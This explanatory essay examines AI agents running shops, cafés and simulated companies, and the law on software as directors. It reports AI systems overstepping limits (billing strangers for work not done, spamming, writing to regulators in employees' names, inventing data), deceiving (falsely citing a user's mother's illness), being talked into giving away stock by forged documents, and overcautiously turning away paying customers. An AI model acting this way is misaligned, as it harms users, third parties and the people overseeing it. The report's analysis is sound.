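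At the shop, one agent proposed decisions and another approved them, a separation Fama and Jensen recommend, but the two agents' judgement was not independent. They tended to miss the same problems, as directors do when they all rely on the same AI summary.

A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

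### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs moved on to full-sized premises in 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages its San Francisco shop, Andon Market. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a payment card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop there and run it profitably. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive.

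The store had made sales but no profit by August. It had no customers and was losing money fast when a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September, according to the headline in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed the Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas make the coffee. By May the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money went on one-time setup costs, so the early loss is weak evidence of bad management.

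Later figures are harder to excuse. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts sales in the first two weeks at about $4,659, so most of the $5,700 came in soon after the café opened. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue, leaving no profit even before the cost of coffee, rent and baristas.

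A new café with a human manager might also have failed. Neither business can be compared with an identical one run by a human, and only controlled experiments can show whether a bad manager or a bad location is to blame.

Both businesses depend on people for more than physical work. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. It also reports that the café's lead agent interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. But Andon Labs legally employs all the workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on the agent's judgement.

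### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published a test of newer models on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists the rules, which included no cold outreach (unrequested messages to strangers) and delivery within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. The figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* give these totals:

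| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it did very little. Fable was the only model with steady sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. It took in about $698 and spent about $1,711, much of it on advertising. Of the clicks on its ads, 1.7% led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with orders of the same size and no extra costs, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 and almost broken even.

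The ranking means little because a single business accounts for half of Fable's total loss. Three days is also a short time to judge a new company. But the published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which mattered a great deal at the café.

### Persuasion by people with something to gain

A shop agent talks mostly with its customers, who want lower prices. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's organisers had to step in to give Seymour Cash the job.

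Reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further when Anthropic lent them the system, talking the agent into giving away its entire stock. Among other tricks, they forged a document in which the company's board suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Cash discussed it with Claudius and then accepted it, and everything became free. A human chief executive could have phoned a director to check whether the board had voted.

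Customers who keep asking make this weakness worse. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of granting each improper request, the chance that it grants at least one of 100 is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Human shopkeepers also make mistakes, but they remember who tried to cheat them yesterday and can ban that person. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Claudius had formal authority over prices, but its most stubborn customers often had the real authority.

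### Lost records

Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days the agent bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that once an order is outside the context window, the agent "completely forgets" it.

Mona made some of the odd purchases because it did not understand the kitchen, and a better memory would not have prevented them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When told of this, it suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff thought the eggs would explode in it.

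Luna wrote and saved an attendance policy for Andon Market, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

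Stan quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. Humans raised the question of firing the worker, approved the AI's answer and acted on it, though headlines described an AI firing a human.

### Instructions read too broadly

Owners usually leave the limits of an instruction unstated because they expect a manager to know them, but some agents treat anything not forbidden as permitted. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours, they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing.

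Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices through a payment service and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them. The experiment shows what can happen when profit is the only stated goal, but not how often a normal business instruction would go wrong, because the directive was unusually broad and Bottleneck Labs had seen destructive behaviour in an earlier run.

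A small errand can have the same result. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes a simulation in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely gave her illness as the reason for the late claim. Three of the assistants threatened to go to court. Few people are likely to regard asking for a refund as consent to share a relative's medical history.

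Agents have overstepped in real shops too. Mona wrote to city regulators in the names of two café employees. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. In Andon Labs' December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to.

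Astra made the opposite mistake in that test, applying the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It also filed 21 requests for human help. Stricter wording may therefore make agents too cautious instead of reckless, which is one reason to put spending limits and approvals outside the model rather than rely on how it interprets instructions.

### What better tools fixed

Defenders of these agents can point to the improvement between the two phases of Project Vend. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure of researching the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure, together with a display of what each item had cost, largely stopped Claudius from selling at a loss by accident. Anthropic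 compares the procedure to bureaucracy, which gives a company a memory that doesn't depend on any one employee.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the tools. The models also changed during the same period, and customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Claudius may have given fewer discounts because fewer people asked for them, not because it had become harder to persuade. The Wall Street Journal's reporters, who were new to bargaining with the agent, still got free goods from the second-phase system with its AI chief executive in place.

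Better tools helped most when the agent lacked a fact that software could supply, such as the cost of a cube. They helped less when it had to doubt what someone told it, know the limits of its authority or realise that a rule it had written months earlier now applied. Luna ran on a newer model than Claudius but still needed a human reminder.

Anthropic also limited Claudius throughout the second phase by giving it no means of paying suppliers, so the agent had to check with a human before every purchase. When the shop made its profits in those months, a person could still stop any order.

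## Experiments on AI as director, chief executive and adviser

Researchers can give an AI and human managers the same company and the same problem in an experiment, but not in a real shop such as Project Vend. They have run such experiments with AI as a board, a chief executive and an adviser. The AI systems did well when they could work out a decision from the papers or data they were given. They did worse after sudden shocks and over long runs in changing markets, where a simple fixed rule beat most models. In the best-known experiment on advice, managers who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than they had made alone.

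### One AI board against six human boards

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 2025, compared six boards of executives with one board of chatbots. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led the study. Each board discussed the same business case from the same agenda for two hours, and the researchers kept a transcript of each meeting. The chatbots took in the meeting papers instantly, followed standard board procedure without human help and kept track of the discussion in a structured memory.

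Independent experts and AI assessors then scored every board on eight criteria: decision quality, ease of implementation, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of discussion and the performance of the chair (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). The AI board scored highest on almost all of them. Assessors complained that the human executives kept going over options without settling on a strategy and had barely engaged with the papers. The AI directors cited figures from the documents and resolved discrepancies between them during the meeting. Humans did better at the informal side of a board's work, such as building trust and showing empathy.

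Some of the criteria favour software. A chatbot always reads the papers, and a program can make sure that every director speaks. The scores measure how well a board discussed the case. No company carried out the boards' decisions, so the scores can't show whether they were right. The AI assessors may have preferred text that resembled their own, and the human experts could probably recognise the AI transcript even if nobody told them which it was.

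The exercise also had only one AI board, and a second run might have gone differently. The finding about humans is better supported, since it rests on six groups. But executives in an exercise can skim the papers without the risk a real director takes of losing money, reputation or a lawsuit. Shekshnia and Yakubovich recommend AI boards for rehearsing a discussion and finding its blind spots. They don't propose replacing directors, and Yakubovich told Stern he couldn't see when anyone would be sure that AI would avoid major mistakes.

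### GPT-4o at a simulated car company

An earlier experiment tested AI as a chief executive. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a game in which 344 students and executives ran a car company between February and July 2024. The game used real data on car prices, sales and economic trends, including the disruption caused by COVID-19. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game and beat the human players on profitability and market share, but after unexpected shocks the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than them.

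Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, thought the AI designed better cars because people let their own taste in shapes get in the way. In an interview reported by Entrepreneur, he said the AI treated the design only as a puzzle about what customers wanted. But when a pandemic hit the simulated market, the model "did not have enough information on how to react in time".

That explanation is not fully convincing. By 2024 GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of writing about COVID-19, and the human players had lived through it. If the players recognised the shock, the game tested how well they could apply what they already knew, and it is weak evidence of how either side would handle something new. Mudassir also founded the firm that designed the game, and the researchers suggested in their article that AI might replace consultancies such as McKinsey.

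### Newer models and the new battery

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but their results in business simulations have not risen steadily. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school teaching game. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years and divides a research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new technology. Early spending on the new technology earns nothing for years. A player who ignores the new technology does well until the market for the established battery declines.

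Each year the model submitted 14 numbers, covering sales forecasts, prices and research budgets, and explained its strategy. Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products so that a model could not recall a published solution. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year.

Several models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. More advanced models released later that year, such as GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell below it. These later models made good profits on the old battery but invested little in the new one. GPT-5's stated reasons for pausing the research were its long lead times and poor fit with the current market.

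The comparison with students is rough, because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The ranking of models also depends on how the score is weighted. An owner who cared only about profit over the eight years might have preferred GPT-5 to o3-mini. To check whether the newer models had misjudged the goal, Allen and McDonald told them to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because it spent so heavily on the new battery that the simulated company fired it.

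GPT-5 did worse than o3-mini, which timed its investment in the new battery well. Allen and McDonald suspect that developers have tuned the newest models for coding, science and chat at the expense of judgement under uncertainty. Teppo Felin of the University of Utah would expect AI to neglect the new battery, because he argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among scholars, that AI learns from the past, while strategy requires reasoning about futures that have not happened. But o3-mini also learned from past text, so backward-looking data cannot explain why GPT-5 did worse.

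### Five hundred days in charge

Longer simulations give an AI more ways to fail. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put each of 16 models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company started with $1 million and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with business customers. It had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, support records and social media posts. Competitors and the economy kept changing.

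Each model played three times. Only three models finished any run with more cash than they started with, and a program that follows fixed rules did better than all of them:

| Chief executive | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
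| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

Judging models by their best run makes a reckless manager look good. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one attempt and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, and the owner of a real company gets only one attempt. The final balance is also an odd measure of management. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and Sol had none by day 420, yet both scored well because they had collected the money before the business failed.

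The comparison with fixed rules is too harsh on the models. The fixed-rule program kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings after trying many combinations in the simulator, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. No human played, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better than Fable.

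*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) had eight AI chief executives compete in one market, also for 500 days. Each company began with $500,000 in cash. Its score was its final cash plus the resale value of leftover stock, minus its starting value. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A fixed rule lost $47,000 but still did better than the other five models, and 145 of the 216 simulated companies lost money. Sol beat the fixed rule here but lost to one in another simulation, so a model's rank depends heavily on the game.

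Yan and colleagues also reran each market with the fixed rule in one AI's place to measure how that AI affected its rivals. Together, the seven rivals did $350,000 better with Astra in the market than with the rule, and $221,000 worse with Sol. Sol took more orders from them, while Astra's rivals saved more by cutting spending than they lost in sales. These are averages over only three versions of the market, and most effects on individual rivals were unstable. Still, Astra and Sol earned similar profits for their own companies but affected their rivals very differently, which a test with only one AI would have missed.

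### Advisers who disagree

Chief executives also have to choose between colleagues who want different things. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate benchmark, also called CEO-Bench, in which five smaller models had to move money between a company's divisions. A finance chief worried about risk, a technology chief wanted investment, an operations chief wanted stability and a marketing chief saw a short-lived opportunity. Each had some private information.

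Of the 65 plans the models produced, 60 obeyed the formal limits on what they could move. The models had more trouble deciding how much to move. Some adopted one adviser's view and ignored the rest. Others chose caution whenever the signals conflicted, or failed to account for their decisions in earlier rounds. Models that engaged more with the disagreement tended to act less boldly, a pattern also seen in human committees.

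The evidence is limited because each model faced only 13 scenarios, once each. Qwen-Plus scored 60 on the easy scenarios and 87 on the ones designed to be hardest, which suggests that the sample was too small or the difficulty ratings were wrong. The same model also simulated the advisers and made the decision in a single pass, so the advisers were not independent of the decision-maker. A model that gives in to one simulated adviser might give in even more easily to a persistent human colleague, but this experiment didn't test that.

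### Managers who asked ChatGPT

Most companies that use AI in leadership use it for advice, so its effect on human judgement matters more than whether it can win a game. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price. Each privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT on their own. Everyone then made a second forecast.

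The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, whereas discussion with colleagues had made forecasts more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers took the ChatGPT users' greater use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

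The evidence on optimism is convincing because participants were randomly assigned and the two groups started with similar expectations. The conversations therefore probably caused the $7.31 difference in how much the groups changed their forecasts. The result on accuracy is weaker because everyone who made a forecast in the same month faced the same outcome. If Nvidia's shares had soared, the added optimism would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate. Decimals are also a crude measure of confidence, since a manager may copy a price of $143.27 from the screen out of laziness without being sure of it.

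The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. A newer model that can look up the news might give different advice, but it may still be optimistic. In a talk at Princeton (2026), Clifton Green reported that language models' average forecasts of share returns were too optimistic, even though the models underestimated how high returns could go. Asking people for the chances of different ranges of returns makes them less optimistic, but this did not help the models, and telling them about that research did little.

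The researchers recommend using ChatGPT and discussion together, but the Nvidia experiment had no group that did both. It also had no group that reconsidered alone, so a second look at a rising chart might have made managers more optimistic even without ChatGPT.

In another experiment, Tim Kanis, Justus Emanuel Mann and Jutta Stumpf-Wollersheim had managers evaluate strategic options under time pressure. According to a summary by the Academy of Management, those with AI considered more factors, but their foresight did not improve, and they felt more overloaded and less responsible for the result. This weaker sense of responsibility could matter most in a boardroom, because a director who doesn't regard a decision as their own has less reason to check it.

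Neither study measures automation bias directly. To do that, researchers would have to give managers deliberately wrong advice and count how many accepted it without checking. The Nvidia study comes closest. Its researchers think many executives gave ChatGPT's view more weight than their own because its answers were detailed and confident. ChatGPT had no formal authority over anyone's forecast, but consulting it moved the average forecast further than talking with colleagues did.

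### Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

A company could try to correct for bad AI advice by having several AI agents vote. In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan predicts that groups of agents that argue and filter ideas will outperform a single prompt. The gain depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they are perfect copies that always give the same answer, five votes are no better than one. In between, suppose they all give the same answer on half of the questions, for reasons they share, and answer independently on the rest:

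| Share of questions on which all five think alike | Majority is right | A unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 99% |
| Half | 77% | 74% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

As the agents become more alike, the majority vote loses some accuracy, but a unanimous vote loses far more of its value. Five independent advisers who agree are almost certainly right, but a director learns little more from five similar advisers who agree than from one of them. This is dangerous because the two cases look the same to the board.

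In Project Vend, for example, two agents running on the same model both missed that their onion contract was illegal. Allen and McDonald found evidence that models from different companies can also share a weakness, since advanced models from both OpenAI and Google neglected the new battery. A board that replaces one of its AI advisers with a rival company's model may therefore get less independence than it expects. The study did not compare copies of one model, which have even more in common.

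Combining several answers can still reduce errors that the answers do not share. Allen and McDonald describe earlier research in which language models ranked 60 start-up business models. The individual judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined ranking was close to that of human experts. Averaging cancels out random errors, but it does not remove a shared preference for the old battery, however many answers are combined.

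Designers can also make copies disagree more by raising the setting that controls how random their answers are. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Machines Argue* describes a system of arguing agents, from a team led by Mudassir, that uses this setting to produce more novel but less consistent answers. The team compared the system with MBA students on a case about rescuing a brewery. More randomness may lead one agent to raise an option that the others missed, but it can't supply information that none of them has.

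### What a simulation leaves out

A high score in any of these games would not show that an AI is fit to run a company, partly because a game has to define success. CEO-Bench defines it as the cash in the bank on day 500. Real directors have to decide how much profit to give up now for a product that might fail, often on behalf of shareholders who disagree. Allen and McDonald came closer to these conditions by not telling the models what to maximise, but they then had to choose the scoring weights themselves.

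Game designers also decide which facts are relevant, and often supply them to the player. Back Bay Battery gives its players tidy reports on customers, technology and finances. CEO-Bench hides more, but its designers still fixed the list of possible events, and most of these events leave traces in a database the agent can search. A real director may have to notice that an important question has not been raised at all. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection, that simulations test performance against known payoffs and not foresight about real uncertainty.

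Finally, nobody in these simulations tries to deceive the chief executive. The customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed rules, partly to avoid a flaw in an earlier simulation, where an AI playing a supplier could reward unrealistic promises. Fixed rules make the scores more reliable, but they leave out deception like that of the reporters who forged a board document in Project Vend. The advisers in Dai and colleagues' scenarios have their own priorities but don't lie about them.

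Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. A model that bankrupts a simulated company with honest customers and a clear goal is unlikely to do better with dishonest customers and a vague goal, but success in the simulation doesn't show that a model can handle those harder conditions.

The score also depends on the software used to run the model. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of their own simpler software, the model took fewer actions and did worse. A company that chooses Fable because of its $12.6 million result but runs it with different tools would be relying on an untested combination.

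### Human directors are seldom tested either

Defenders of AI can reply that companies choose human directors on much weaker evidence. Boards usually judge candidates on their career, references and an interview, and few ask them to work through a case first. The six human boards in the INSEAD experiment might not have passed such a test. Managers also already had the bias seen in the Nvidia experiment without ChatGPT. *Research*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that financial executives are badly overconfident about the stock market and give unrealistically narrow ranges for its return over the next year.

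INSEAD's abstract cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. AI would only have to advise better than the weakest director on each board to meet that standard, but the result suggests that many chief executives doubt whether companies' methods of selecting directors work.

The argument is a good reason to test human candidates more, rather than to test software less. A human executive's record mixes skill with luck, but it comes from real companies, where goals conflict and some people lie. Former colleagues can describe how the candidate behaved when a deal went wrong. A language model has no such record for most of the jobs a board might give it. Its supplier can also replace it with a new version at any time, and GPT-5's result on Back Bay Battery shows that the new version may be worse at the job.

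A company can test software as often as it likes, which is a clear advantage over human candidates. Claude Fable 5's best 500-day run in CEO-Bench cost about $265 in model fees, so a firm could afford to repeat such a test hundreds of times before each update, which no human candidate would agree to. Csaszar wants a standard set of AI tests covering what a company would want to know about any chief executive, such as knowledge of the industry, attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes. A board could give most of these tests to its human candidates too.

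The introduction to the journal issue that carried the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that companies will first hand over the strategic tasks where performance is easiest to measure, rather than those that require the deepest reasoning. On that view, software would take over sales forecasts, such as those Einstein makes at Salesforce, long before decisions about mergers.

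## Whether the law lets software be a director or officer

The law can bar an AI from office even if it passes every test a company sets. Delaware and Germany expressly reserve board seats for human beings, and Finland does so in effect. The UK and Hong Kong let one company be a director of another in some cases, but software doesn't qualify because it is not a company. Delaware is less strict about officers, so a firm there has more freedom to call a program its chief executive than to give it a board seat.

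### Where every director must be human

Delaware's rule matters most in the US because so many large American companies incorporate there. Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company's charter can override many of the section's other rules, but not this one. California and Nevada also require human directors, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada sets a minimum age of 18.

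Section 141(a) is worded more broadly. It lets the charter transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons" and omits the word "natural". A charter could perhaps give some of those powers to another company, but software is neither a human nor a legal person.

German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints the management board. Section 76(3) of the Stock Corporation Act (AktG) allows only "a natural person having legal capacity without any restrictions" to serve on the management board, in the English translation from juris. The law on private companies (GmbH) has the same rule for their directors, according to the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection.

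Finland's Companies Act takes the opposite approach and lists who can't be a director. The list in chapter 6, section 10, as translated by Finlex, covers legal persons, minors, people with a guardian or restricted legal capacity, and bankrupts. Software isn't on the list, but that is a weak argument that Finland permits it, because the Act excludes even 17-year-olds for lack of legal capacity, and software has none. The law firm Castrén & Snellman also reads the Act as excluding software. The Act does let a board invite non-members to its meetings, so a Finnish company could use software as an observer.

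### Companies as directors

Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The other directors can be any legal person, including a company or a firm, according to the official note on the section in *Companies Act 2006* (2006).

Hong Kong has a similar rule for some private companies. The Hong Kong Companies Registry's *Restricting Corporate Directorship in Private Companies* explains that public companies, companies limited by guarantee and private companies in a listed group can't have corporate directors. Other private companies can, if at least one director is human. A company that ignores an order to appoint a human director faces a fine of HK$100,000 plus HK$2,000 a day, or HK$830,000 after a year.

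None of this lets software serve as a director, because a corporate director is itself a legal person. Once someone registers a company, it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. If it fails in its duties as a director, a court can order it to pay. A program has no such standing. It is something a person or company owns or licenses.

Software could still control a corporate director's vote indirectly. Suppose a British company has two directors, Anna and a second company, Beta Ltd, whose only director is a man who always votes as a program recommends. Each company has a human director, so the arrangement meets section 155, but the program has real authority over one of the two votes. Beta's director can stop following the program at any time, and his duties determine whether he should follow it so closely.

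The UK decided more than a decade ago to restrict corporate directors, but the restriction is not yet fully in force. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* contains a new section 156A, under which "a person may not be appointed a director" unless that person is a natural person. An appointment that breaks the rule would be void and a criminal offence. Existing corporate directors would lose their seats after a year unless ministers made an exception, and every company would still need at least one human director. Since March 2024 the main provision has been in force only "for specified purposes". The law firm Gateley reported in *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* that the government meant to bring in the ban, and Mishcon de Reya described the timing as unclear in *Companies House reform*. A government notice, *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies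 House changes come into force*, also postpones identity checks for corporate directors.

The ban would end arrangements like Beta's unless an exception covered them. Section 156A(4) also keeps anyone who purports to act as a director liable as one, even though the appointment is void. Hong Kong's legislature considered nearly identical wording in the Companies Registry's *Companies Bill*.

### Chief executives and other officers

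Section 142 of Delaware's law leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, and does not repeat the words "natural person". A board could therefore name a program chief executive by resolution without breaking any express ban in that section. But its wording seems to imply that a person of some kind holds each office. For example, it allows the same person to hold several offices and provides for vacancies caused by death or resignation. A court would probably treat an AI chief executive as a tool, whatever its title, and look for the humans who used it.

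The company would need human officers anyway. Section 142 requires enough officers to sign legal documents and share certificates, and one of them must record the meetings of directors and shareholders. For companies listed in the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify the financial reports personally. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

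In Germany, the management board runs a stock corporation, so section 76(3) also covers its top executives. Finland applies its list of excluded persons to the managing director, who must also live in the European Economic Area. British company law has no statutory office of chief executive, so a firm could give software that title as long as its directors met the legal requirements.

Below the board, a company can give software substantial power through contracts and internal rules. It can let a program pay invoices up to £10,000, forbid managers to grant a loan that the program rejects, or count the program's vote in a unit's leadership team, as Tieto did. Such rules are valid because someone with lawful authority adopted them, and that person can also withdraw them. US states generally accept contracts formed by automated systems even if no human reviewed them.

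Delaware gives boards a limited way to let a program's output trigger a board decision. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, and section 141(f) lets a consent take effect on a future event within 60 days. For example, a board could agree to buy a warehouse if a program's sales forecast passes a set figure by the end of next month. The directors would legally have made the decision, but the forecast would determine whether it took effect. Any director could revoke their consent before it took effect.

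### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a way for software to control a company without holding any office. He set it out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), which Fagan cites. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American type of business whose owners are called members. They can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's route has four steps:

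1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers the program, and any equipment and money it needs, to the company.
4. The member withdraws. The company now has no members, but it still exists and its agreement still tells it to follow the program.

The program controls a legal person, the company, without becoming one itself. The company can own the program's computers, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Fagan also credits Bayern with the point that a bank account can function without a human holder, since a bank could accept instructions from anyone or anything with the passcode.

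The fourth step is the weakest, because under the model statute on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the statute does not list it among the rules members may not change. Under Delaware's LLC law, a company also dissolves once its last member is gone, unless someone takes that member's place. In a variant of the plan, two LLCs own each other, so neither runs out of members.

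A court could reject the plan even if each step seemed to fit the words of the statute. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it probably cannot bind a company when nobody is left to be a party to it. Legislators gave LLCs flexible rules so that owners could arrange their own affairs, and probably never considered a company without owners. No court is known to have upheld the full arrangement. These objections seem stronger than Bayern's reading, but they would matter only once someone took the company to court, and it might trade for years before that happened.

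Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned against companies that no human controls in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. States compete for the fees that companies pay to incorporate, so a ban in 49 states would fail if the fiftieth allowed them. Many registries also do not record who controls a company, so the authorities might not notice that no human was in control.

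Fagan approaches the problem through property law. He imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails its subscribers and takes payments. If the record of its owner vanished, the newsletter would carry on, but the tax authorities would not know whom to tax. Fagan would let the first person to take control of such a system become its owner. A government or charity would pay a bounty if the system was not otherwise worth claiming. Under this rule, someone would replace the missing member of Bayern's company, so the program would not be left in charge.

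The member can get nearly the same result more simply by staying, signing the same agreement and never interfering. The company then avoids the 90-day rule, and the program runs the business from day to day. A court could still order the member to switch the program off.

### Bills to close the gaps

Several American legislators want to ban AI officers. *Ohio House Bill 469* would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and void any such appointment. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis, *H.B. 469*, explains that the bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood and marriage. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. Missouri's legislature received a similar bill, the Missouri House of Representatives'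 *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, in 2025 and another version in the 2026 session.

A ban of this kind would change little for directors in states that already require them to be human. It would matter more for officers, because a law like Delaware's does not expressly bar software from being one, and it would probably make a title like Tang Yu's legally void. Its effect on Bayern's company is harder to predict, because the program there has no title and the company just follows its output. A court would have to decide whether that counts as a "similar role".

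### Proposals to admit AI directors

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, want to let a company hire a firm to act as its board. They argue that individual directors work part-time and know too little about the business, whereas a specialist firm could employ full-time experts and would have a reputation to protect. Their proposal would suit software well, though it was not about AI. The firm would hold the seat, own the assets a court could seize, and choose which programs to use. Delaware would have to remove the requirement in section 141(b) that directors be natural persons. The UK already lets companies serve as directors if at least one director is human, but a ban that has not yet taken effect would end this.

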